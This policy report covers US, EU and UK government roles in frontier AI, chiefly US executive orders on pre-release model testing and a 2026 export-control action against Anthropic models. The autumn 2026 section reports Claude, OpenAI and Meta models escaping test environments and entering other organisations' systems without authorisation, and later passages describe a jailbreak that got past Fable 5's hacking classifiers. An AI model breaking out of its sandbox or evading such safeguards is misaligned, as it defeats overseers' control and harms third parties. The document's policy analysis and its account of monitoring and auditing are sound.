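# State involvement in frontier AI capability in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

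## What counts as state involvement in frontier AI capability?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. Private companies do nearly all of that work. The leading developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all under American ownership, and the best-known European developer is the French company Mistral. Governments also subsidise chip factories, buy the finished models, run their own computers and sometimes hold a model back. Since 2023 the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have each changed how much of this they do, and observers often disagree about whether a given government is becoming more or less involved. Much of that disagreement arises because they count different activities as involvement.

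### What it takes to build a frontier model

A general-purpose model is software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can apply them to many tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes development in stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, they feed it to the model for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. An algorithm adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections (its weights) whenever the model makes mistakes. Post-training refines the result, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. The developer then builds the model into a product, releases it and keeps updating it. These stages require compute, energy, data, researchers and capital, and a government can act on each of these inputs.

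Compute is processing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's supply at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, or roughly 17 times its supply two years earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A government can therefore influence a developer indirectly by subsidising chip factories, licensing chip exports or putting pressure on cloud companies. These measures also affect many other users of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government can also run its own machines, but this has become the exception.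 Companies own 80% of AI supercomputers, up from 40% in 2019, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*.

The availability of energy matters more than its price. According to the figures in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front and only $0.9 billion a year to operate, but the power has to be available in one place. Thirty gigawatts of demand would equal about 90% of the UK's power generation and half of France's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Governments get involved through planning permission, grid connections and land, and through tax rules, some of which don't mention AI. Most American states, for example, exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, as Epoch AI assumes in its cost model.

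Copyright and privacy law decide what data a developer may use, and the state holds valuable data of its own, such as health records. Immigration rules and research grants affect where researchers work. Pay is a large cost, though smaller than compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent roughly $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on compute for research and training, $2.7 billion on running models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else.

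A government can also help finance AI development by lending, providing guarantees, investing or promising to buy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing one leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, a small sum compared with Anthropic's budget. Most of the difference goes on experiments, failed attempts and models that are never released. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 went on the final training runs of models it released. Laws that single out models by their training compute are therefore based on a small part of the effort. By August 2026 the largest developers were planning infrastructure worth tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far beyond their profits, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). At that scale, a grant that would have transformed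 a laboratory in 2023 may make little difference.

### Five roles

State involvement is any of five roles that a government can take in frontier AI.

- A funder pays part of someone else's costs through grants, subsidies, loans or tax relief. The US CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises semiconductor factories, is an example.
- An owner holds shares or other claims on a company, as the US government has done since 2025 with the chipmaker Intel.
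- A customer buys models or services. The US military was using Anthropic's Claude models in classified systems before the two sides fell out in early 2026 over the limits on that use.
- A builder creates capability that the public sector itself runs or directs. The European Commission has turned public supercomputers towards training AI models, under the name "AI factories".
- A gatekeeper can delay, condition or stop the training, release or export of a model. In 2026 the US government had access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model restricted for a time.

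Testing a model before release, with the developer's consent, is a borderline case of gatekeeping. The government learns a good deal about the model but cannot block its release, and it becomes a gatekeeper only when it gains some means of doing so.

A state's roles can vary independently. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI safety in January 2025, and took the Intel stake the same year. The R Street Institute's *The United States must reject government control of artificial intelligence*, a free-market polemic, counts a dozen companies in which the administration obtained equity or "golden shares" (special shares that carry a veto) within about a year. One of them is U.S. Steel, where the administration used its share to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. Although U.S. Steel is not an AI company, the case shows that a government can get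 real control from a very small holding. A large holding without votes may bring in dividends but no influence.

The state's roles as owner and gatekeeper can also conflict. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a state with shares in an AI company may become less willing to investigate it or to enforce product-liability rules against it. Kalash proposes putting any shares in a separate public fund with little or no voting power, away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI.

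### Why strict regulation is a poor measure

Whether governments appear to be withdrawing from AI depends on whether safety rules are the only policies counted. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* argues that they are withdrawing, with Washington attacking state-level AI laws without a federal law to replace them and Brussels scaling back its own. *The mirage of AI deregulation* (Nelson, 2026), an editorial in *Science*, instead describes Washington's approach as one of the most interventionist technology policies in a generation, counting investment in private firms, immigration controls and research funding as ways of shaping AI. *Don't be fooled. The US is regulating AI* (Lévesque and Alanoca, 2025) extends the point to both the Biden and Trump administrations. This criticism does not come only from the left. *Trump's AI Action Plan*, from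 the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, raises the suspicion that the 2025 plan deregulates on paper while practising industrial policy.

These readings are compatible on the facts, since the Böll Foundation counts rules while Nelson counts ways the government can exert influence. But Nelson's list stretches the idea of intervention by including federal overrides of state laws. Overriding those laws is a use of federal power, but it reduces gatekeeping over developers unless Washington replaces them with a federal check.

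Strict regulation may also go with less involvement, not more. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, found in its 2024 essays on AI industrial policy that governments often combine active support for the industry with weak regulation, and that both serve the same end. Judged only by its regulations, such a government would seem to be withdrawing just as it was becoming more involved. Conversely, a government can pass a demanding law for AI developers and still own no chips, fund no models and buy nothing from them.

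*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose project had support from Amazon and Microsoft, offers a better classification. It uses two axes, the state's control over AI and the concentration of private power. CERRE warns against reading American policy since mid-2025 as conventional deregulation and sees it moving closer to China's, with firms increasingly serving state aims. It describes the EU as an assertive regulator of powerful companies and places the UK among the "middle powers", which have limited control over firms based elsewhere. But its single axis for control combines very different things: the US ranks high because the state wants to steer the whole industry, and the EU ranks high because it has passed a law.

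Separate roles avoid this. A move is toward intervention when it gives a government more of one of the five roles, and away from intervention when it gives some up. Three questions settle how much the move weighs:

1. Which role changed?
2. Is the change binding, or can a company (or the government itself) walk away from it?
3. Has the government committed money or power, or only announced that it will?

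By this test, the revocation of the 2023 order was a binding step away from gatekeeping, and the Intel purchase was a committed step toward ownership. These steps need not be offset against each other. The €20 billion InvestAI initiative, which the European Commission announced in 2025 to establish very large data centres, points toward funding and building, but it remains only an announcement until the money is committed. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of the large AI companies would not change any of the state's roles unless Congress enacted it.

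The second question is the hardest to answer in practice. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes reports that several AI executives now believe Washington expects early access to their models, although the formal arrangement is voluntary. Such an expectation should not count as a legal duty. But if a government stops a release and the company complies, the government has used power, even if the legal basis is unclear.

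### Two meanings of "nationalisation"

Nationalisation in the narrow sense means that the state seizes a company, its models, its computers and its staff's work, and from then on decides what they do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has speculated about this outcome, and Kalash thinks it is unlikely in most democracies.

The broad sense covers a gradual build-up of public claims on companies that stay in private hands. Kalash includes equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls, the allocation of compute, public wealth funds and national-security vetoes, and concludes that nationalisation has already begun. The Cairo Review makes a similar distinction between "hard" nationalisation, which it treats as a last resort in a crisis, and a "soft" kind already under way, in which developers come to resemble defence contractors. The R Street Institute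 uses "soft" nationalisation to mean equity stakes and profit-sharing, which concern who gets the returns rather than who controls the models. Political argument blurs the two meanings further. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, responded to a proposal for public shareholdings by warning against nationalisation, while Trump was also considering public stakes.

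The broad sense of "nationalisation" catches slow changes that nobody would call a takeover, but it also covers too much. By Kalash's list, most arms manufacturers and many drug companies are already nationalised. It seems better to keep the word for a state taking full or partial ownership or control of a private developer. A 5% public stake in OpenAI would then be a small partial nationalisation. The Intel stake is not one, because Intel makes chips and does not train frontier models. Subsidies and contracts are other kinds of involvement.

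### Where the three stood in late 2023

In the United States, private laboratories developed the frontier models. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, but faced no specific penalty if they did not. An executive order that October required developers to report safety tests of the most powerful models. The federal government was much firmer about hardware. It had imposed binding controls on chip exports to China since 2022 and subsidized chip factories at home. It owned no stake in any AI developer. Even its main attempt to provide AI resources publicly, a pilot scheme to give researchers access to computing and data, invited AI companies to donate some of those resources.

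In late 2023 the European Union was negotiating the AI Act, a general law that the Commission had proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The open question was what to require of the large models underlying such products. France, Germany and Italy argued that strict requirements would stop Europe from competing, reportedly at the urging of Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December. Within three months Mistral, the hoped-for European champion, had sold a minority stake to Microsoft. The EU had public supercomputers, but it had only begun to redirect them from general science to training large AI models.

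In November 2023, when it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the UK government turned a small taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), with technical staff to examine frontier models but no legal power to demand access to them. Matt Davies, writing in the AI Now Institute's collection, saw a risk that it would end up providing voluntary services to the large companies. The government also planned to put close to $1.5 billion into compute, more than three times what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, though by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending as much roughly every two weeks.

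## How did the US move from rejecting oversight to reviewing models before release?

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, created the first federal legal duty specifically for companies training very large AI models. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, well above the amount used for any model then on the market. A company planning such a training run had to notify the Commerce Department, describe how it protected the model's weights from theft, and share the results of its safety tests.

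An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can bind private companies only where Congress has already given the president the power to do so. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950 that lets the government steer industrial production towards defence and demand information about industry's capacity. The reporting duty used only the power to demand information, so officials could learn that a model was dangerous but had no means under the order to stop its release. Critics, mostly Republicans, objected that Congress had never meant a law about wartime supply to be used to supervise software.

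### Repeal, and what survived it

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later, in Order 14179, he called for an action plan and told agencies to undo any actions under the revoked order that hindered American AI leadership. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* contrasts that line with what came later. The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, was mainly a programme for removing rules, building data centres faster and exporting American technology.

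The administration kept the Commerce Department's testing centre. Biden's officials had founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Action Plan recommended that it evaluate frontier models for national-security risks. The administration therefore rejected the legal duty in 2025 but continued to test models with their developers' agreement.

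Congress had passed no safety law for frontier developers, so some states wrote their own. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and in December Trump tried to get a similar result without Congress. His order "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" instructed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome. States on that list risked losing some federal broadband money. The order could not itself cancel a state law, which takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, but at the end of 2025 the federal government was challenging almost the only binding safety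 rules that American frontier developers faced at home.

### What Mythos could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, but did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the model's hacking ability to its skill at writing and reasoning about code. Within a few weeks the model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had hit five million times without catching the problem. The model also chained several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, into an attack that gave an ordinary user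 complete control of the machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human steering.

Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

The British government's AI Security Institute soon ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. It also succeeded 73% of the time on individual expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The simulated network had no active defenders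 and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the test showed a danger to small, poorly defended organisations but did not show how Mythos would do against a well-defended one. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that by mid-May a newer version had completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which the first version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

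### How it changed minds in Washington

The Treasury was among the first to react. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives about what the model could do to their sector. Kevin Hassett, head of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. On 30 April, according to the law firm Jones Walker, the administration blocked Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing. The government had not yet written any procedure for this kind of gatekeeping.

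Testing before release also spread. By early June, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to let CAISI test their models for national-security risks, as CSIS notes. Participation is voluntary, and the tests focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

The White House meanwhile drafted an order to formalise early access, and invited the heads of the leading companies to watch Trump sign it on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning to pass on a worry in parts of the industry that a "voluntary" review would become a licensing requirement, slow American developers and help China. Axios'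 *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead.

Some in the industry and in Trump's own movement disagreed with the callers. OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*. Days earlier, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had asked him to make testing of advanced models mandatory, which went further than anything in the draft. Twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed a nearly identical text in private.

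Transformer reads this as proof that capable models force even governments that oppose regulation to adopt it. CSIS argues almost the opposite, that Mythos did very little to change the administration's approach. Mythos does explain the timing of the order and why it covers cyberattacks but not biological weapons. It explains much less about the form of the order, because people who wanted licences, compulsory tests or no oversight at all had the same evidence. The president chose something close to the arrangement that CAISI already had.

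### The order of 2 June, step by step

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, is mostly about the government's own defences. Its strictest requirements apply to federal agencies, which had 30 days to start hardening their networks and to form a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The Attorney General must also prioritise prosecuting hackers who use AI. Only Section 3 covers the review of frontier models.

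1. Within 60 days the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the electronic spying agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which protects civilian networks) develop a classified benchmarking process that measures how good a model is at cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting White House and other officials, decides where the threshold lies. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
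3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets that description.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get the model early, so that they can protect critical infrastructure such as banks and power grids.

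Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations was public, so a developer could work out in advance whether a training run would exceed it, but compute is only a rough guide to danger. The new threshold is based on a test of cyber capability, which is what worries the government. However, a developer cannot know from public information whether its next model will meet the new threshold, and officials can change it without public notice, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns.

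Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before a model's release to other trusted partners. The partners then get their own period of early access, which has no fixed length. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) instead describes the 30 days as coming before public release. The agencies also have no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered. A cautious developer might therefore wait much longer than a month before launch.

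The last part of Section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order does not specify what happens if the government finds a model too dangerous to release.

Frazier and Rozenshtein found the same refusal in a leaked copy of the May draft, so Sacks and his allies did not win it by stopping the first signing. They did win a shorter review period. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. The cut mattered commercially because companies were releasing models so quickly. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, pointed to a recent three-month stretch with six releases. At that pace,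 newer models could overtake a model before a 90-day review ended. BGR identifies one other notable change, which gave the Commerce Secretary a formal role in the consultations. The draft had gone directly to the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body.

Crowell & Moring considers Trump's order the most far-reaching federal venture into the AI market so far because it asks for the model itself, while Biden asked for test results. But Trump's request is voluntary, whereas Biden's reporting duty was compulsory, and the testing centre had already been getting access to unreleased models since 2024 under its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2026, the president personally backed such access for the first time, and the intelligence and security agencies took the lead in work that civilian scientists at NIST had been doing.

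### A framework that few have read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time, on 1 August. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House discussed the framework with companies the next day, but more than a month later it was still unpublished. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking for its release. Officials had previewed it to a selected group of technology companies that left out most smaller and open-source developers.

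The coalition argues that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories, which can plan a launch around rules they have seen while everyone else has to guess. Other burdens fall unevenly. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, advise developers to consider obtaining security clearances for staff who will deal with the classified tests, which is a minor expense for Google but a serious one for a start-up. Staged release to trusted partners also makes little sense for developers who publish their models' weights, because anyone will soon be able to download the model.

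One could reply that few small companies will train a model close to the threshold. Publishing the benchmark would also make it less useful, because developers could train their models to do well on it and attackers could learn which abilities worry the NSA. That is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but it does not justify hiding the procedure, such as who decides, how long they may take and what a developer can do if it disagrees.

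### Autumn 2026: self-policing with a presidential signature

Over the following weeks, attention moved from what people might do with AI models to what the models did on their own. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models had also gone beyond test environments. An Anthropic engineer resigned and publicly warned about where AI development was heading.

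Trump responded on 29 September with two documents. The first, Executive Order 14434, instructs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", except in statutory texts, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The new usage is confusing because researchers normally use the word for systems far more capable than any human, but it does not change anyone's duties.

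The second was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not on the list. Each company commits to four layers of control. First, it monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems found.

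The auditor is the most important of these because it is the only one from outside the company. But Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Companies can also limit what outside evaluators see, or stop using them. The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the Accord morally binding. By early November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

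On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. The Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relies on a *Wall Street Journal* account of the group's charter, reports that officials intend industry to keep the main responsibility for managing risk. The Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter also has the group examine whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. Such a duty would restore part of what Trump abolished on his first day. Two Democratic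 members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, doubted that a task force without congressional backing would produce lasting protections.

### The centre that does the testing

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and a tenth of the usage credits that Anthropic set aside for Project Glasswing. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre while also running NIST. The centre has stopped publishing reports on how particular models performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

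Control of the centre has been moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, dates the start to about April, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A month later the Associated Press described an informal reporting line already in place.

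The change may help the centre, because a tiny office inside NIST can't easily get a response from a company's chief executive or the NSA, and closeness to the president may bring it money. The risk is that the people who measure a model's danger now answer to people with a political interest in the result. The main protection against this was publication, which let outsiders compare the centre's findings with their own, but publication has stopped.

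### Congress and the states

Everything described so far rests on presidential orders or agreements, and Congress could replace either with a law. The most modest proposal, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the centre into law and authorise its funding. The House science committee advanced it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the centre harder for a president to close, but it would not require companies to submit models.

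In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to put them through testing at the Department of Energy before deploying them. Those who did not would be fined at least $1 million a day. Trahan prefers a middle course, in which the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The government would accredit private organisations to work inside the laboratories, and these would call in federal or state enforcers when a company fell short. Their role resembles that of the Accord's external auditor, except that a company could not choose an unaccredited organisation or dismiss the one it had.

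The hardest issue to negotiate is whether federal law should override state AI laws. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argues that a single federal law should replace them because frontier development is plainly a matter of interstate commerce and national security. Many who accept the principle want Congress to pass its own safety rules before it overrides California's. The June order did not address the issue, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, although overriding state laws had been the administration's main AI cause six months earlier.

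The midterm elections of November 2026 did not directly change any of this. The new members take their seats in January 2027, and any bill the old Congress has not passed by then lapses. That includes Obernolte's bill, which supporters will have to introduce again.

### How voluntary is the review?

A company that doesn't give the government access to its model before release breaks no federal law. The June order contains no penalty for refusing, and the Accord and the testing agreements impose no new regulatory duty. This supports Senator Bernie Sanders's criticism that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute makes the opposite criticism, that the order is not really voluntary.

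Thierer has the stronger argument about the largest developers. Levi and colleagues expect that a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts, get federal cybersecurity help or become a trusted partner for other developers' models. The government has also shown in 2026 that it will act against a developer by other means, first by blocking the expansion of Glasswing, then through an export-control directive in June and in its dispute with Anthropic over military use. These actions make a request for 30 days' access difficult to refuse. Small developers with no federal business face much less pressure, so the framework may in practice mainly bind the companies that were already cooperating.

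Although developers cannot refuse the government access to their models, they do not need its approval to release them. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote in May that voluntary review was as far as this administration's policy would go, not a first step toward stricter policy, and the Accord, four months later, went no further. The government sees a model early and has a say in who else gets early access. It has no agreed standard that a model must meet, so it has no regular way to fail a model.

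Officials can withdraw from the arrangement as easily as companies can. They stopped publishing test results without changing any rule, and a later president could revoke Order 14409 in a day. Developers also get no assurance in return for cooperating. Section 5 preserves every power agencies already hold under other laws, so a model can go through the full 30 days of review and still face restrictions once it is on the market.

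## How has the US government restricted particular models and companies?

Ten days after President Trump signed Order 14409, which ruled out mandatory licences for new AI models, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence for two of its models. Commerce acted under export-control law, one of the powers the order had left in place.

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, while a narrow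 one produces only a specific result.

### The letter of 12 June

The dispute began with a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the government turned to export controls after failing to get Anthropic to pause the release.

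Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

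The document was an "is informed" letter. Most export controls work through published regulations, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs them, can also privately notify a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), points out that BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. However, the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

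The letter applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, giving controlled chip designs to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco legally counts as exporting them to Canada. The rule does not apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

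Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as statutory authority. The act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick also cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including China and Russia. That regulation fits the letter badly because the letter also covered nationals of every other country, and Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use for the models.

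The requirement applied to foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately, so the company switched off both models for everyone within hours. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days. Commerce did not need another department's agreement to act. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

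### How serious was the jailbreak?

The administration and Anthropic described the Amazon finding very differently. According to the administration's account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies found a workaround in Fable 5 that gave access to the full hacking ability of Mythos. David Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety.

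Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow jailbreak that essentially asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When the company later ran the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the one exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the licence requirement denied foreigners a capability that a Chinese developer already offered them.

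Anthropic had an interest in that result, but its comparison is specific enough that Amazon or the government could repeat it, whereas officials gave their account in general terms. The government had also had an earlier chance to look for such problems. In the weeks before launch, American officials, the UK's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak.

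The official who spoke to Axios also argued that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. This reason had less to do with Amazon's report, and it justifies a temporary halt more coherently than the jailbreak alone. However, it would apply to any developer's model with similar abilities, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict those other models.

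### How the controls ended

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies named in an annex. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) notes that the letter did not mention Fable 5. For a few days, vetted organisations could therefore use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5, the consumer version with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

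Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The withdrawal had three conditions, according to DW, which drew on a Reuters report of Lutnick's letter. Anthropic would look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company did not keep its promises.

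Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It will give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to work with the testers. It will notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks and show them its reports on attackers before publishing them. It will also set aside computing power for joint research and work with other developers on a shared voluntary standard.

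Much of this resembles what the June order invites every developer to do. But if Anthropic refuses to cooperate on a future model, Commerce could now reimpose a licence requirement on models that customers already use. Commerce's letter gave it a degree of leverage that the White House had just declined to give itself through a general order.

### Does using a hosted model count as an export?

Fable 5 runs in a data centre, which receives a user's prompt and returns the model's answer. The user never receives the model's weights, which are needed to run a copy. Whether Commerce had the power it claimed depends on which part of this process the law covers.

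The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself, and giving a foreign employee direct access to them is probably a release. But a control limited to the weights would not apply to customers, and would apply to only some of Anthropic's staff, possibly including people the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

Some of the model's answers might also qualify as controlled technology. The export regulations define technology broadly enough to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and Rozenshtein suggests that an answer enabling a cyberattack could fit that definition. Giving such an answer to a user would clearly be a release. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not identify any category of answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone build.

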